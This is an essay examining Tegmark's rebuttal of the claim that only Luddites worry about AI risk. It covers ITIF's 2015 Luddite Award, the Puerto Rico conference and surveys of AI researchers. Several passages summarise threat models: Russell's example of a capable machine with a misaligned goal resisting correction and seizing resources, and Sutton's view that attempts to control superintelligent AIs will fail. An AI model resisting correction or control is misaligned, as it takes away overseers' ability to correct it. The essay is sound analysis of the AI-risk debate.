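# Tegmark's reply to the claim that only Luddites worry about AI risk

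## What Tegmark said and whom he was answering

The physicist Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tried to correct several "myths" about artificial intelligence (AI), including the claim that only Luddites worry about it. He does so in the first chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017), his popular book about the future of AI. Almost the same passage appears in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tegmark founded FLI, a nonprofit, in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In this dispute, people use the word to accuse someone of fearing or opposing technology, often from ignorance.

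Human-level AI would do nearly all intellectual work as well as a person; Tegmark's stricter definition covers any cognitive task. Superintelligence would greatly outperform the best humans in practically every field. Since designing AI is intellectual work, a good enough system might repeatedly improve itself and far surpass people. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and remain under control.

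Tegmark fears that such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, not that it would be malicious. In an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a passenger tells an obedient car to get to the airport as fast as possible and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit." A superintelligence with the wrong goal might treat people the way dam builders treat an anthill in a valley they are about to flood, destroying it without any ill will toward the ants.

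### The passage and the map of opinion around it

Tegmark describes the misconception as the belief that the only people who have concerns about AI and call for safety research are "Luddites who don't know much about AI." He replies that when Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, mentioned this idea in a talk at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the audience laughed loudly. Tegmark doesn't state the inference, which is presumably that a room full of AI researchers found the idea absurd because it didn't describe them. Because he words the claim with "only," one well-informed person who worries is enough to refute it, but showing that informed people usually worry, or that they are right to, would take much more.

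He then turns to a related misconception, that support for AI safety research is hugely controversial. He argues that people can favor a modest investment in such research without thinking the risk is high, provided they think it isn't negligible, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. The analogy works as long as the investment's downsides are small. Some of Tegmark's opponents think they aren't, because they think talk of danger is itself harmful.

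Earlier in the chapter, Tegmark sorts opinions by two questions: when human-level AI will arrive, if ever, and whether it will be good for humanity. Digital utopians mostly expect it within twenty to a hundred years and are nearly certain it will turn out well. His main example is Larry Page of Google, who at a party in July 2015 accused Elon Musk of being "specieist" for ranking silicon-based life below carbon-based life. Techno-skeptics aren't worried either, but only because they think superhuman AI is hundreds of years away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100 percent sure it wouldn't happen in Tegmark's lifetime, and repeated the figure when Tegmark emailed to ask whether he meant 99. Tegmark himself belongs to the beneficial-AI movement and presents Russell as its model member. The movement holds that advanced AI may come this century and that work now can improve the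 outcome.

Tegmark writes that each of these schools includes world-leading experts and deserves to be taken seriously. He doesn't say this of Luddites, who appear only in the caption to his diagram, as people who are "convinced of a bad outcome and oppose AI," and he names no champion for them. Unlike the Luddites in the myth, people who fit this definition might know a great deal about AI.

Tegmark admits that the charge once had some basis. In the decade or so before 2015, he says, most of the research on long-term AI risk came from a handful of people who weren't professional AI researchers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Mainstream researchers often dismissed the subject as Luddite scaremongering. Many of the AI researchers Tegmark knew who had some concern hesitated to voice it for fear of looking like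 "alarmist technophobes." If he is right, fear of the label silenced the people who could have shown it was wrong. Leonardo Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of the book, describes the same circle less favorably, as physicists who popularize science and some wealthy industrialists. Impett grants that AI researchers are involved but disputes that the movement "emerged organically."

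### The press

Tegmark blames journalists for much of the apparent quarrel. He writes that fear sells, and that an article that uses an out-of-context quotation to proclaim imminent doom can draw more clicks than a balanced one. Two people who know each other's positions only from such articles will think they disagree more than they do.

Tegmark's first example is Bill Gates. He says a techno-skeptic who has read about Gates only in a British tabloid may wrongly think Gates believes superintelligence is imminent. Gates's own words, reprinted in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), support Tegmark's point. Gates expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well," and thought they would become a concern a few decades later.

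The other example is Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, who said, "Fearing a rise of killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Tegmark says he personally knows that Ng cares about AI safety, despite what this remark may suggest. He says Ng puts short-term problems first simply because he expects human-level AI later. That explanation is a little too simple, because a few pages earlier Tegmark reports that Ng told him in Boston that the worry itself might do harm by distracting people and slowing progress in the field. Newspapers did not invent this disagreement, which is about the harm worrying might do as well as about dates.

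The general complaint about the press is better supported. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) put Gates, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in "one camp" and people who thought doomsday concerns overblown in another. A writer in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* accused tech reporters of turning the technology into "a carnival sideshow." Jesse Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, describes a radio discussion with Eric Horvitz, then head of research at Microsoft, whom some had contrasted with Gates. Horvitz said that the reported disagreements were overblown. But some of the alarming language came from Musk and Hawking themselves. Musk compared AI research to "summoning the demon," and Hawking said that full AI could end the human race.

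### Three accusations in one word

Someone who calls a person a Luddite may mean that the person is ignorant of AI, is hostile to technology, or wants to slow AI down. One of these can be true without the others; a leading researcher, for example, can want to slow AI down. Evidence against one allegation therefore may not count against another. Russell's textbook shows that he isn't ignorant of AI, but it doesn't show how fast he would like AI to develop.

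Tegmark words the myth mainly as a charge of ignorance, but he also answered the other two allegations at the time. In an interview for Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, he said that what some people misread as scaremongering was "simply safety engineering," as when NASA thought through everything that could go wrong on the way to the moon. He answered those who would stop technology by calling that course "a suicide recipe," since without better technology an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe us out. FLI's stated position was likewise to speed up safety research and not to impede AI, which is hard to reconcile with its later calls for a pause and a prohibition.

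The historical Luddites don't fit the charge of ignorance very well. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a critique from 2016, says they did not try to stop all innovation in textiles. They smashed the machines that threatened, "quite realistically," to put them out of work, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offense. The economist Paul Krugman, whom the article quotes, thinks their petitioners were not foolish to ask how men without work would feed their families. Krugman writes that mechanization did eventually raise British living standards, but it is far from clear that typical workers gained anything early on, and those it hurt most were often people who had worked to acquire valuable skills that then lost their value. Such people had every reason to know what the new machines could do.

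### The Luddite Award

Tegmark was answering a view that people really held. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used to give an annual mock honor for obstructing innovation, the Luddite Award. On December 21, 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees, and the first entry was "alarmists, even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking," who were touting an AI apocalypse. The others included the paper industry, states that limited license plate readers, and Ohio, for banning red light cameras. Andrew Maynard noted in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* (2015) that Musk's company SpaceX launched and landed a rocket that same day. The previous year's award had gone to four states for stopping Tesla, another of Musk's companies, from selling cars directly to the public, according to the Kurzweil Library's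 *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015).

ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies," according to Emily Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, which is the third of the allegations above. ITIF also made the first allegation in its report, arguing that anyone who said devices like IBM's Watson would become smart enough to take over the world misunderstood "what AI is and where it stands today."

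ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, allowed that it was debatable whether AI would ever become fully autonomous. But he wrote that it "should not be debatable" that the prospect was a long way off, "more like a century than a decade," so worrying now was premature. He also argued that doomsday scenarios made it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support research. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he warned that a continued campaign could "dry up funding for AI research," except for money spent on controlling AI. He asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race." Losing the funding would mean losing the benefits, which for ITIF were above all higher productivity, more jobs and better wages. WRAL TechWire's *Will AI really kill us* (2016) reported that the think tank published its own list of five AI myths in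 June 2016, the last of which was that AI will exterminate humanity.

The argument about money concerns the effects of what the worriers say, so its strength doesn't depend on how much they know.

Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* on December 24, three days after the nominations. They answered ITIF's report in three points.

Tegmark first disputed the label itself. He pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed two open letters, one in support of beneficial AI and one against offensive autonomous weapons. If Gates and Musk were Luddites, then so were Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the fathers of computer science and control theory, who had both seen that superhuman AI could be a problem, and "the word has lost its meaning." He also said the movement wanted to ensure that AI research could continue, not to slow it,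 with the help of $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation. These names are a good answer to the charges of ignorance and hostility, but a weaker answer to ITIF's own definition, since a great innovator can still try to hold back a particular technology.

That came up directly in the second point, because ITIF had also nominated the advocates of a ban on "killer robots." Atkinson thought such weapons would spare soldiers and might even reduce civilian casualties. Russell and Tegmark compared the AI researchers who opposed them to the biologists and chemists who had supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which neither stopped those sciences from flourishing nor harmed American security. They added that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide potential risks to protect their funding. On weapons, the two men openly defended holding a technology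 back, arguing that a field can survive the loss of one application.

Last, they defended long-term safety research, which ITIF thought unnecessary and bad for funding. They said Atkinson had given no argument that it was unnecessary, except to declare it beyond debate that advanced AI was far off, when researchers' estimates ran from never to not very far off. The hardest questions might take decades to answer, so it was prudent to start early. Without answers, a local failure of control like the stock market's "Flash Crash" could reduce public confidence and slow AI development. AI had also attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate heated up, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, the research company that Musk had just helped to start. ITIF had said only that funds *could* dry up, and this investment is evidence that they hadn't by then, though funding might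 have grown even faster without the alarm.

Tegmark was replying to the nominations, before ITIF announced the award in January 2016 after a month-long public vote. The alarmists won with 27 percent of the vote, a clear lead in a field of ten. In the *Independent* article *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Doug Bolton (2016) wrote that neither Musk nor Hawking had been directly named as a nominee, but the December announcement names both. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, complained that attacks like ITIF's made the debate look illegitimate and gave the largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered. Eden's think tank had a stake in this because it had studied the subject since 2009.

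By then Atkinson had softened the charge. In ITIF's announcement, he asked of Musk and Hawking, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites?" and answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said he could hardly think of anyone who invested as much in AI research, including safety research, as Musk did. But he faulted them for giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse by demonizing AI in the popular imagination. He had withdrawn the allegation of hostility but still accused them of slowing AI down, now as an effect of what they said rather than as their aim. He left open whether they understood AI. Neither man was an AI researcher, and Tegmark's case on that point rests much more heavily on Russell.

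## Russell and the Puerto Rico conference as evidence

Tegmark's argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. According to the myth, everyone who worries about advanced AI is ignorant of AI or hostile to technology.
2. Stuart Russell worries about advanced AI.
3. Russell is neither ignorant of AI nor hostile to technology.
4. Therefore the myth is false.

The reasoning is valid, since one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. Nobody seriously disputes that Russell knows the field. The guest biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describe him as a Berkeley professor and a winner of the Computers and Thought Award, whose textbook with Peter Norvig had appeared in 13 languages. His talk in Puerto Rico is the best evidence that he worries about AI risk and that he isn't hostile to AI.

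Someone could defend the myth by counting worry itself as a form of hostility, but then the myth would be true by definition and we would learn nothing from it about the people it describes. A more sensible defender would say that nearly everyone who worries is a Luddite, which is probably what most people mean by "everyone" anyway, and one professor can't refute that. Tegmark would need a stronger conclusion, either that leading AI researchers disagree about the danger or that most of them worry. The first requires several leading researchers on each side, and the second requires a fair sample of the field, which a conference doesn't provide.

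### What Russell told the audience

Russell began his talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, with the field's goal of building intelligent systems, "the more intelligent, the better." He believed researchers had good reason to expect success but had given little thought to what would follow. One slide shows an email from a superior alien civilization warning that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, along with humanity's out-of-office reply.

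He then corrected some misconceptions. He wrote that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but breakthroughs are hard to predict, so a non-negligible chance of it in the medium term was worth addressing now. He added that it would need only an internet connection to be dangerous, not armies of robots.

Russell's central worry, like Tegmark's, was a competent machine with the wrong goal, a problem he called value misalignment. If a system's objective leaves out something people care about, the system gains nothing by protecting it and will give up any amount of it for a slight gain in what the objective rewards. One of Russell's examples is a system told only to cure cancer, where nothing in the objective would keep the system from harming the subjects of its experiments. King Midas's wish for everything he touched to turn to gold similarly left out other things he cared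 about.

Misalignment becomes more dangerous because of instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal. A machine built to calculate pi, for example, will calculate more digits if it keeps running, keeps its goal, and acquires more computers and money. This doesn't matter much when the machine is weak and its objective is harmless, but a very capable machine with the wrong objective would have reason to resist correction and compete with people for resources.

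Russell proposed that the field aim for "provably beneficial" AI. One method he discussed was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what people value by watching what they do. He admitted that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that values differ between cultures, but there is a vast amount of human behavior to learn from. Russell is unlikely to be hostile to AI, since he proposed a new research program for it.

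Near the end of his slides, Russell listed four responses he expected to hear. He answered "It'll never happen" with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, the day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The slides contain no explicit answer to "It's too late to stop it," but just before that response Russell argued for starting early because commercial and military momentum would only grow. He answered "You can't control research" by noting that biologists had restricted their own experiments on recombinant DNA after a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, and that American regulators don't allow the genetic modification of human embryos.

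The last response was "You're just Luddites!!" Russell wrote that the goal was "not to stop AI research" but to let it continue by making sure it turned out well. He said that keeping AI under control should be an ordinary part of the field, as containment is in fusion research, and he called this common sense rather than ethics.

Russell's comparison of AI safety to fusion containment answers the charge of hostility well, because the people who work on containment most want fusion to succeed. It is weaker as a prediction about AI researchers. A fusion reactor doesn't work without containment, so its builders can't put the problem off, whereas a company can sell a useful AI system long before anyone knows how to control a much more capable one. Fission is closer to the case Russell had in mind, since a chain reaction can run out of control. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent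 AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he compared calling people who worry about AI risk Luddites to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out that fission needs controlling. He was answering Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had likened the fears of Musk and Hawking to those of weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms.

### The meeting and its guests

The conference ran from Friday, January 2, to Monday, January 5, 2015, in San Juan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), it opened with a morning of overview talks on law, economics and the prospects for human-level AI, plus one by Russell on the long-term future. Later sessions covered AI's economic impact, how and when researchers might create human-level AI, whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction," and the law and ethics of autonomous systems.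 A typical session had a few twenty-minute talks and a panel, and guests had two hours each afternoon for informal discussion on the beach. The organizers kept the press out and promised that nobody would share a speaker's words without permission.

Jaan Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, provided the money and support for the conference. The scientific organizing committee had eleven members, nine of whom worked in AI, including Russell, Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Horvitz and Norvig may not have attended, since neither appears in the list of participants or the caption to the group photograph.

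The list has 77 names. The table counts each person once, by the main job in their biography, except that founders and staff of four institutes concerned with existential risk all go in the second row. The table therefore counts Tegmark there rather than as a physicist. Where a biography doesn't mention the institute, the affiliation comes from the person's signature on the open letter discussed below.

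| Group | Who belongs to it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | People whose main work is AI or machine learning research, in universities or companies, including graduate students | 23 |
| Risk institutes | Founders and staff of FLI, CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 19 |
| Other academics | Economists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists, physicists and others | 17 |
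| Executives, investors and others | Everyone else, mostly from companies and investment funds | 18 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Counting Margaret Boden, Owain Evans, Neil Jacobstein and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman as AI researchers would raise the number of researchers to 27. The list also leaves out a few people in the photograph, such as the writer Sam Harris. But on any reasonable count, only about a third of the guests were AI researchers.

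That third included Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, and Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Tom Mitchell, a past president of AAAI, had founded the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg came from DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever from Google. Richard Sutton had written the original paper on temporal difference learning, a basic method for learning from reward. People like these don't spend a weekend discussing an intelligence explosion if they think only cranks take it seriously, though they might well come to argue against it.

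The laughter is much weaker evidence. A listener could find it absurd to call Russell a Luddite and still think he was wrong about the danger, and others may have laughed because people had called them Luddites too. Nobody recorded who laughed, and about a quarter of the guests came from institutes that exist to study such risks. The story also comes from Tegmark, who was one of the hosts.

FLI also chose the guests, which creates a selection bias, meaning that they may not represent AI researchers as a whole. Neither Rodney Brooks nor Andrew Ng, the skeptics Tegmark quotes in his book, is on the guest list. The conference therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI researchers worry. The same bias affects FLI's poll of the researchers there on when human-level AI would arrive. The argument from Russell still holds, because he is a counterexample regardless of how he was selected.

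Impett's complaint in New Left Review that the movement didn't begin among engineers in machine learning laboratories is mostly right. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and one of the conference's organizers, gave a similar history in Puerto Rico. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled a panel on AI's long-term future that AAAI had convened in 2008 and 2009. At the time, warnings of risk came from outside the field, and the researchers thought them too alarmist. Five years later, Selman wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers," mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. If so, AI researchers became worried late and partly through other people's efforts, but mainly because of developments in their own field.

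### How worried were they?

Selman was not very worried about an AI takeover. Days after the conference, he told Popular Science that it was one angle "you could worry about, but it's not that big of a worry for us." He was more concerned that a system with a high-level goal might achieve it in a way nobody had anticipated, for example by violating a mortgage applicant's privacy. He thought superintelligence was a job for "a few people," who could try to define the problem, and he doubted that adding computing power would cause an explosive rise in ability. The magazine's writer added, without giving figures, that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority," which fits what Selman said.

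Selman nonetheless helped organize the conference and write its research priorities. FLI later recommended him for a $24,950 grant to study AI progress using computational complexity theory, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Bart Selman*. Someone can support research on a danger partly because they hope to show that it is small.

Dietterich, the president of AAAI, also rejected much of the rhetoric about existential risk, though he accepted the need for precautions. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), he argued that an intelligence explosion wouldn't happen by accident. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover shortcuts that make hard computations manageable, design new computing devices that exploit those shortcuts, and give the devices the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and he knew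 of no system that had taken it. He argued that engineers could easily limit the resources they gave a new device, but he couldn't rule out an explosion. He concluded that people must not grant autonomy to systems they don't understand and can't control.

Sutton, who spoke just before Russell, put the chance of human-level AI at 25 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040 in his slides, *Creating Human-level AI*. He told the audience that the AIs "will not all be under our control" and that ordinary humans would inevitably become less important. Unlike Russell, he thought the danger lay in trying to keep control. He compared this to slavery, which he considered both wrong and likely to fail, and warned that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. "Many here are trying to make slavery work," he wrote. He advised sharing power, building institutions in which people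 and AIs could compete and cooperate, and including AIs in our circle of empathy. In a later abstract, *The future of AI*, he urged people to avoid centralized control based on fear and to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure."

Some lists of AI researchers who take the risk seriously include Sutton because of these slides. He expects AI to become more powerful than we are, but he does not share Russell's fear, so including him is misleading if the list implies that he does. On the same morning, Russell and Sutton, both leading researchers, agreed that machines would probably surpass us but disagreed about what to do. The meeting therefore supports the claim that experts disagree, although they were not simply divided into the worried and the unworried.

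"Worry" can also mean at least three things. A person may think that the risk merits some research, that catastrophe is fairly likely, or that AI development should slow down. It is possible to hold any one of these views without the others. Someone might consider even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe ample reason to slow down. Another person might put the chance at 30 percent and still oppose slowing down, because they expect that a less careful country would take the lead.

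The open letter that came out of the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asked people only to endorse research on making AI robust and beneficial. Its signatories agreed that this research was "both important and timely" and that useful work could begin at once. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence or extinction, although an accompanying document on research priorities had a section on superintelligence. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories by January 11, and the total number of signatories later passed 8,000. They included Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and a well-known skeptic, and Etzioni, who accused others of Luddism. Their signatures are good evidence that support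 for safety research wasn't confined to Luddites, but no evidence that either man feared a catastrophe.

In their talks, Russell, Selman and Dietterich all supported research on the problem. None of them gave a numerical probability of catastrophe. Russell said explicitly that he did not want to stop AI research, though he was open to regulation if it proved necessary.

### Tegmark's insurance argument

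Numbers make Tegmark's comparison with home insurance easier to test. If a $400,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $400, so a policy that repays the full value is worth at least that much. Most owners would pay somewhat more, because losing a house hurts more than a thousand times as much as losing $400.

Safety research can't repay anyone after a catastrophe. It can only make the catastrophe less likely, so it is more like a sprinkler system than an insurance policy, and its value depends on how well it works. Leaving aside any extra dislike of risk, it pays if

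probability of catastrophe × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what reducing the risk is worth. American officials value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Research that removed only a tenth of that risk would still be worth $10,000 per person, or $500 a year for twenty years, which is about 0.6 percent of GDP. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In his full model, the best level of spending on AI risk is usually at least 1 percent of GDP a year. The exceptions are mostly cases in which the risk is low and the spending does little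 to reduce it.

A small program, such as the one Musk funded with $10 million, has to achieve far less. Valuing each life at $10 million and counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States puts the loss at $3.4 quadrillion. If the risk is 1 percent, the program breaks even by removing one part in 3.4 million of that risk. Even if the risk is one in a million, the program has to remove only about 0.3 percent of it.

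Critics think such figures show what is wrong with the argument. Etzioni called it "silly" in a 2020 article because "it can be used to justify just about anything." He compared it to Pascal's wager, as did Impett in his review of Tegmark's book. The wager holds that one should act as if God exists because the alternative risks eternal hell. Etzioni pointed out that one can equally imagine a God who punishes every Christian act with hell, so infinite stakes can support contradictory conclusions. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Derek Leben recalls that a German chemist sued in 2008 to stop physicists from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, in case it made a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Most physicists dismissed the danger as extremely unlikely.

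A blogger replies in *Response to Oren Etzioni* that the probability isn't tiny. The blogger argues that human-level AI was far more likely to arrive soon than a reader was to have a car accident that day, and that nobody calls wearing a seatbelt a Pascal's wager. This is a fair reply, but the arrival of human-level AI isn't yet a catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe is smaller. The stakes in the calculation above are also finite. At odds of one in a trillion, the expected loss would be $3,400, and the $10 million program would be a waste of money even if it removed the whole risk. Etzioni's objection is stronger against people who multiply the loss by trillions of future lives, which Jones's main calculation doesn't do.

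His point about contradictory conclusions is harder to answer. Safety research might also increase the danger, for instance by helping companies build more capable systems sooner. The share of the risk removed would then be negative, and multiplying it by a larger loss would make the research look worse. Anyone who uses the insurance argument therefore needs some reason to think the research helps on balance, as well as a probability that isn't negligible.

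The downside also depends on the proposal. The main downside of a research program is the grant money, plus any harm that talk of danger does to the field, which Ng and Atkinson thought was considerable. The downside of a slowdown includes every delayed benefit, including medical advances that would have saved lives. Jones found in earlier work that if AI reduces mortality, people may rationally accept fairly large existential risks to have it. A risk that easily justifies $10 million of research might therefore be much too small to justify delaying AI by ten years.

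## The skeptics' claim that most experts are not worried

In 2015, a common answer to Musk, Hawking and Gates was that none of them worked on AI and that the people who did weren't worried. Ramez Naam's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) made this case by quoting four AI researchers. Etzioni said that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy," but that a smart computer need not create its own goals. Michael Littman of Brown University took some near-term dangers seriously, such as trading algorithms crashing the economy, but thought it was unrealistic to predict computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us." LeCun said most people who asked what would stop a superintelligent AI from removing its own safeguards weren't AI researchers, or even computer scientists. Ng said most people he talked to didn't think the field was on a path to sentience.

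Much of this doesn't address Russell's worry, because a machine can pursue a badly chosen objective without being conscious or having invented the objective. But Naam asked who worries, and the four count toward the answer whether or not their reasons are good.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied with an opposing list. To qualify, a person had to be a prominent AI researcher, either a full professor with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry. They also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence, a near-term "singularity" of runaway machine intelligence, or both. Alexander named twelve people, including Russell, Shane Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Marcus Hutter and, from an earlier generation, Turing and I. J. Good. People who expected superintelligence and looked forward to it could also qualify. The roboticist Hans Moravec,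 for example, welcomed robots as our evolutionary heirs.

Alexander thought skeptics and believers differed mainly over when to start preparing. Both sides said that human-level AI was nowhere near, that nobody should panic or ban research, and that a few bright people should probably start on the problem. LeCun himself had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising deserved some thought about precautions. Alexander's description was fair in 2015, before some of those worried about AI began calling for a ban.

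Alexander's and Naam's lists show that some AI researchers worried and others didn't. They don't show how common either opinion was, because each author went looking for people who held it. If only one AI researcher in a hundred worried, a field of 20,000 would still contain 200 of them, enough for an impressive list. Finding out what most researchers think requires surveying a representative sample.

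### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people it honors for sustained contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41 percent) answered. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results as percentages, from which the numbers of people can be calculated.

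| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon." He put 92.5 percent of the Fellows in that category by adding the last two rows, and concluded that few experts thought AI a threat to humanity. But the second and third rows add up to 75 percent who expected superintelligence to arrive someday. Most of the people in both totals are the same 54 Fellows, who answered that it was more than 25 years away, and some of them may have had 2045 in mind and others 2500.

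In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni's poll had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Bostrom also thought superintelligence might take longer than most surveyed experts expected. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by Etzioni's logic we should ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change more than 25 years away.

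Etzioni's response, on November 2, 2016, was friendly but didn't answer the main objection. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, which his article had offered. His data were good evidence that eminent researchers thought superintelligence was distant, but they didn't show how dangerous those researchers thought it would be.

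### The smaller polls on the other side

Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey Bostrom had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, which did ask about harm. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

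This survey also has a serious sampling problem. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think they can build it. The conference group also had a higher response rate, 64 percent compared with 31 percent overall.

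Respondents as a whole gave an average probability of 18 percent to an existential catastrophe, while the most-cited authors gave 8 percent. Dafoe and Russell did rely on the most-cited group, more than half of whom saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad." But that group had only 29 people, so half of it is about 15, and an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe.

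FLI's poll in Puerto Rico is an even weaker guide to the field, because FLI chose the guests. Like Etzioni, FLI also asked about dates rather than danger. The average answer for when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2045, though some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. The poll does support the point Tegmark used it to make, that experts disagree about the date.

Walsh ran a larger survey in early 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition. The median date for a 50% chance of AI meeting that definition was 2061 among 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among several hundred readers of a news article about poker-playing AI. The skeptics were therefore right that specialists at the time expected a longer wait than interested outsiders did.

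### The large surveys of published researchers

The best-known evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six leading AI venues in 2023, asking nearly the same questions each time. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) gives the results of the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest.

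| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21.5% | 17% | 15% |
| Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | early 2060s | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | late 2130s | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
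| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | nearly half | 69% | 70% |

For the fifth row, respondents assumed that machines would someday outperform people at every task, and divided 100 percent among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." Some respondents in the later surveys were also asked more directly about the chance that progress in AI would one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." In 2023, 1,321 people answered this question, and their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

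Whether the typical AI researcher is worried depends on the standard used. A person who gives a 5 percent chance of extinction expects things to go well, but few of us would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Most respondents think the risk merits some research, which is the weakest standard of worry, but don't think catastrophe is likely.

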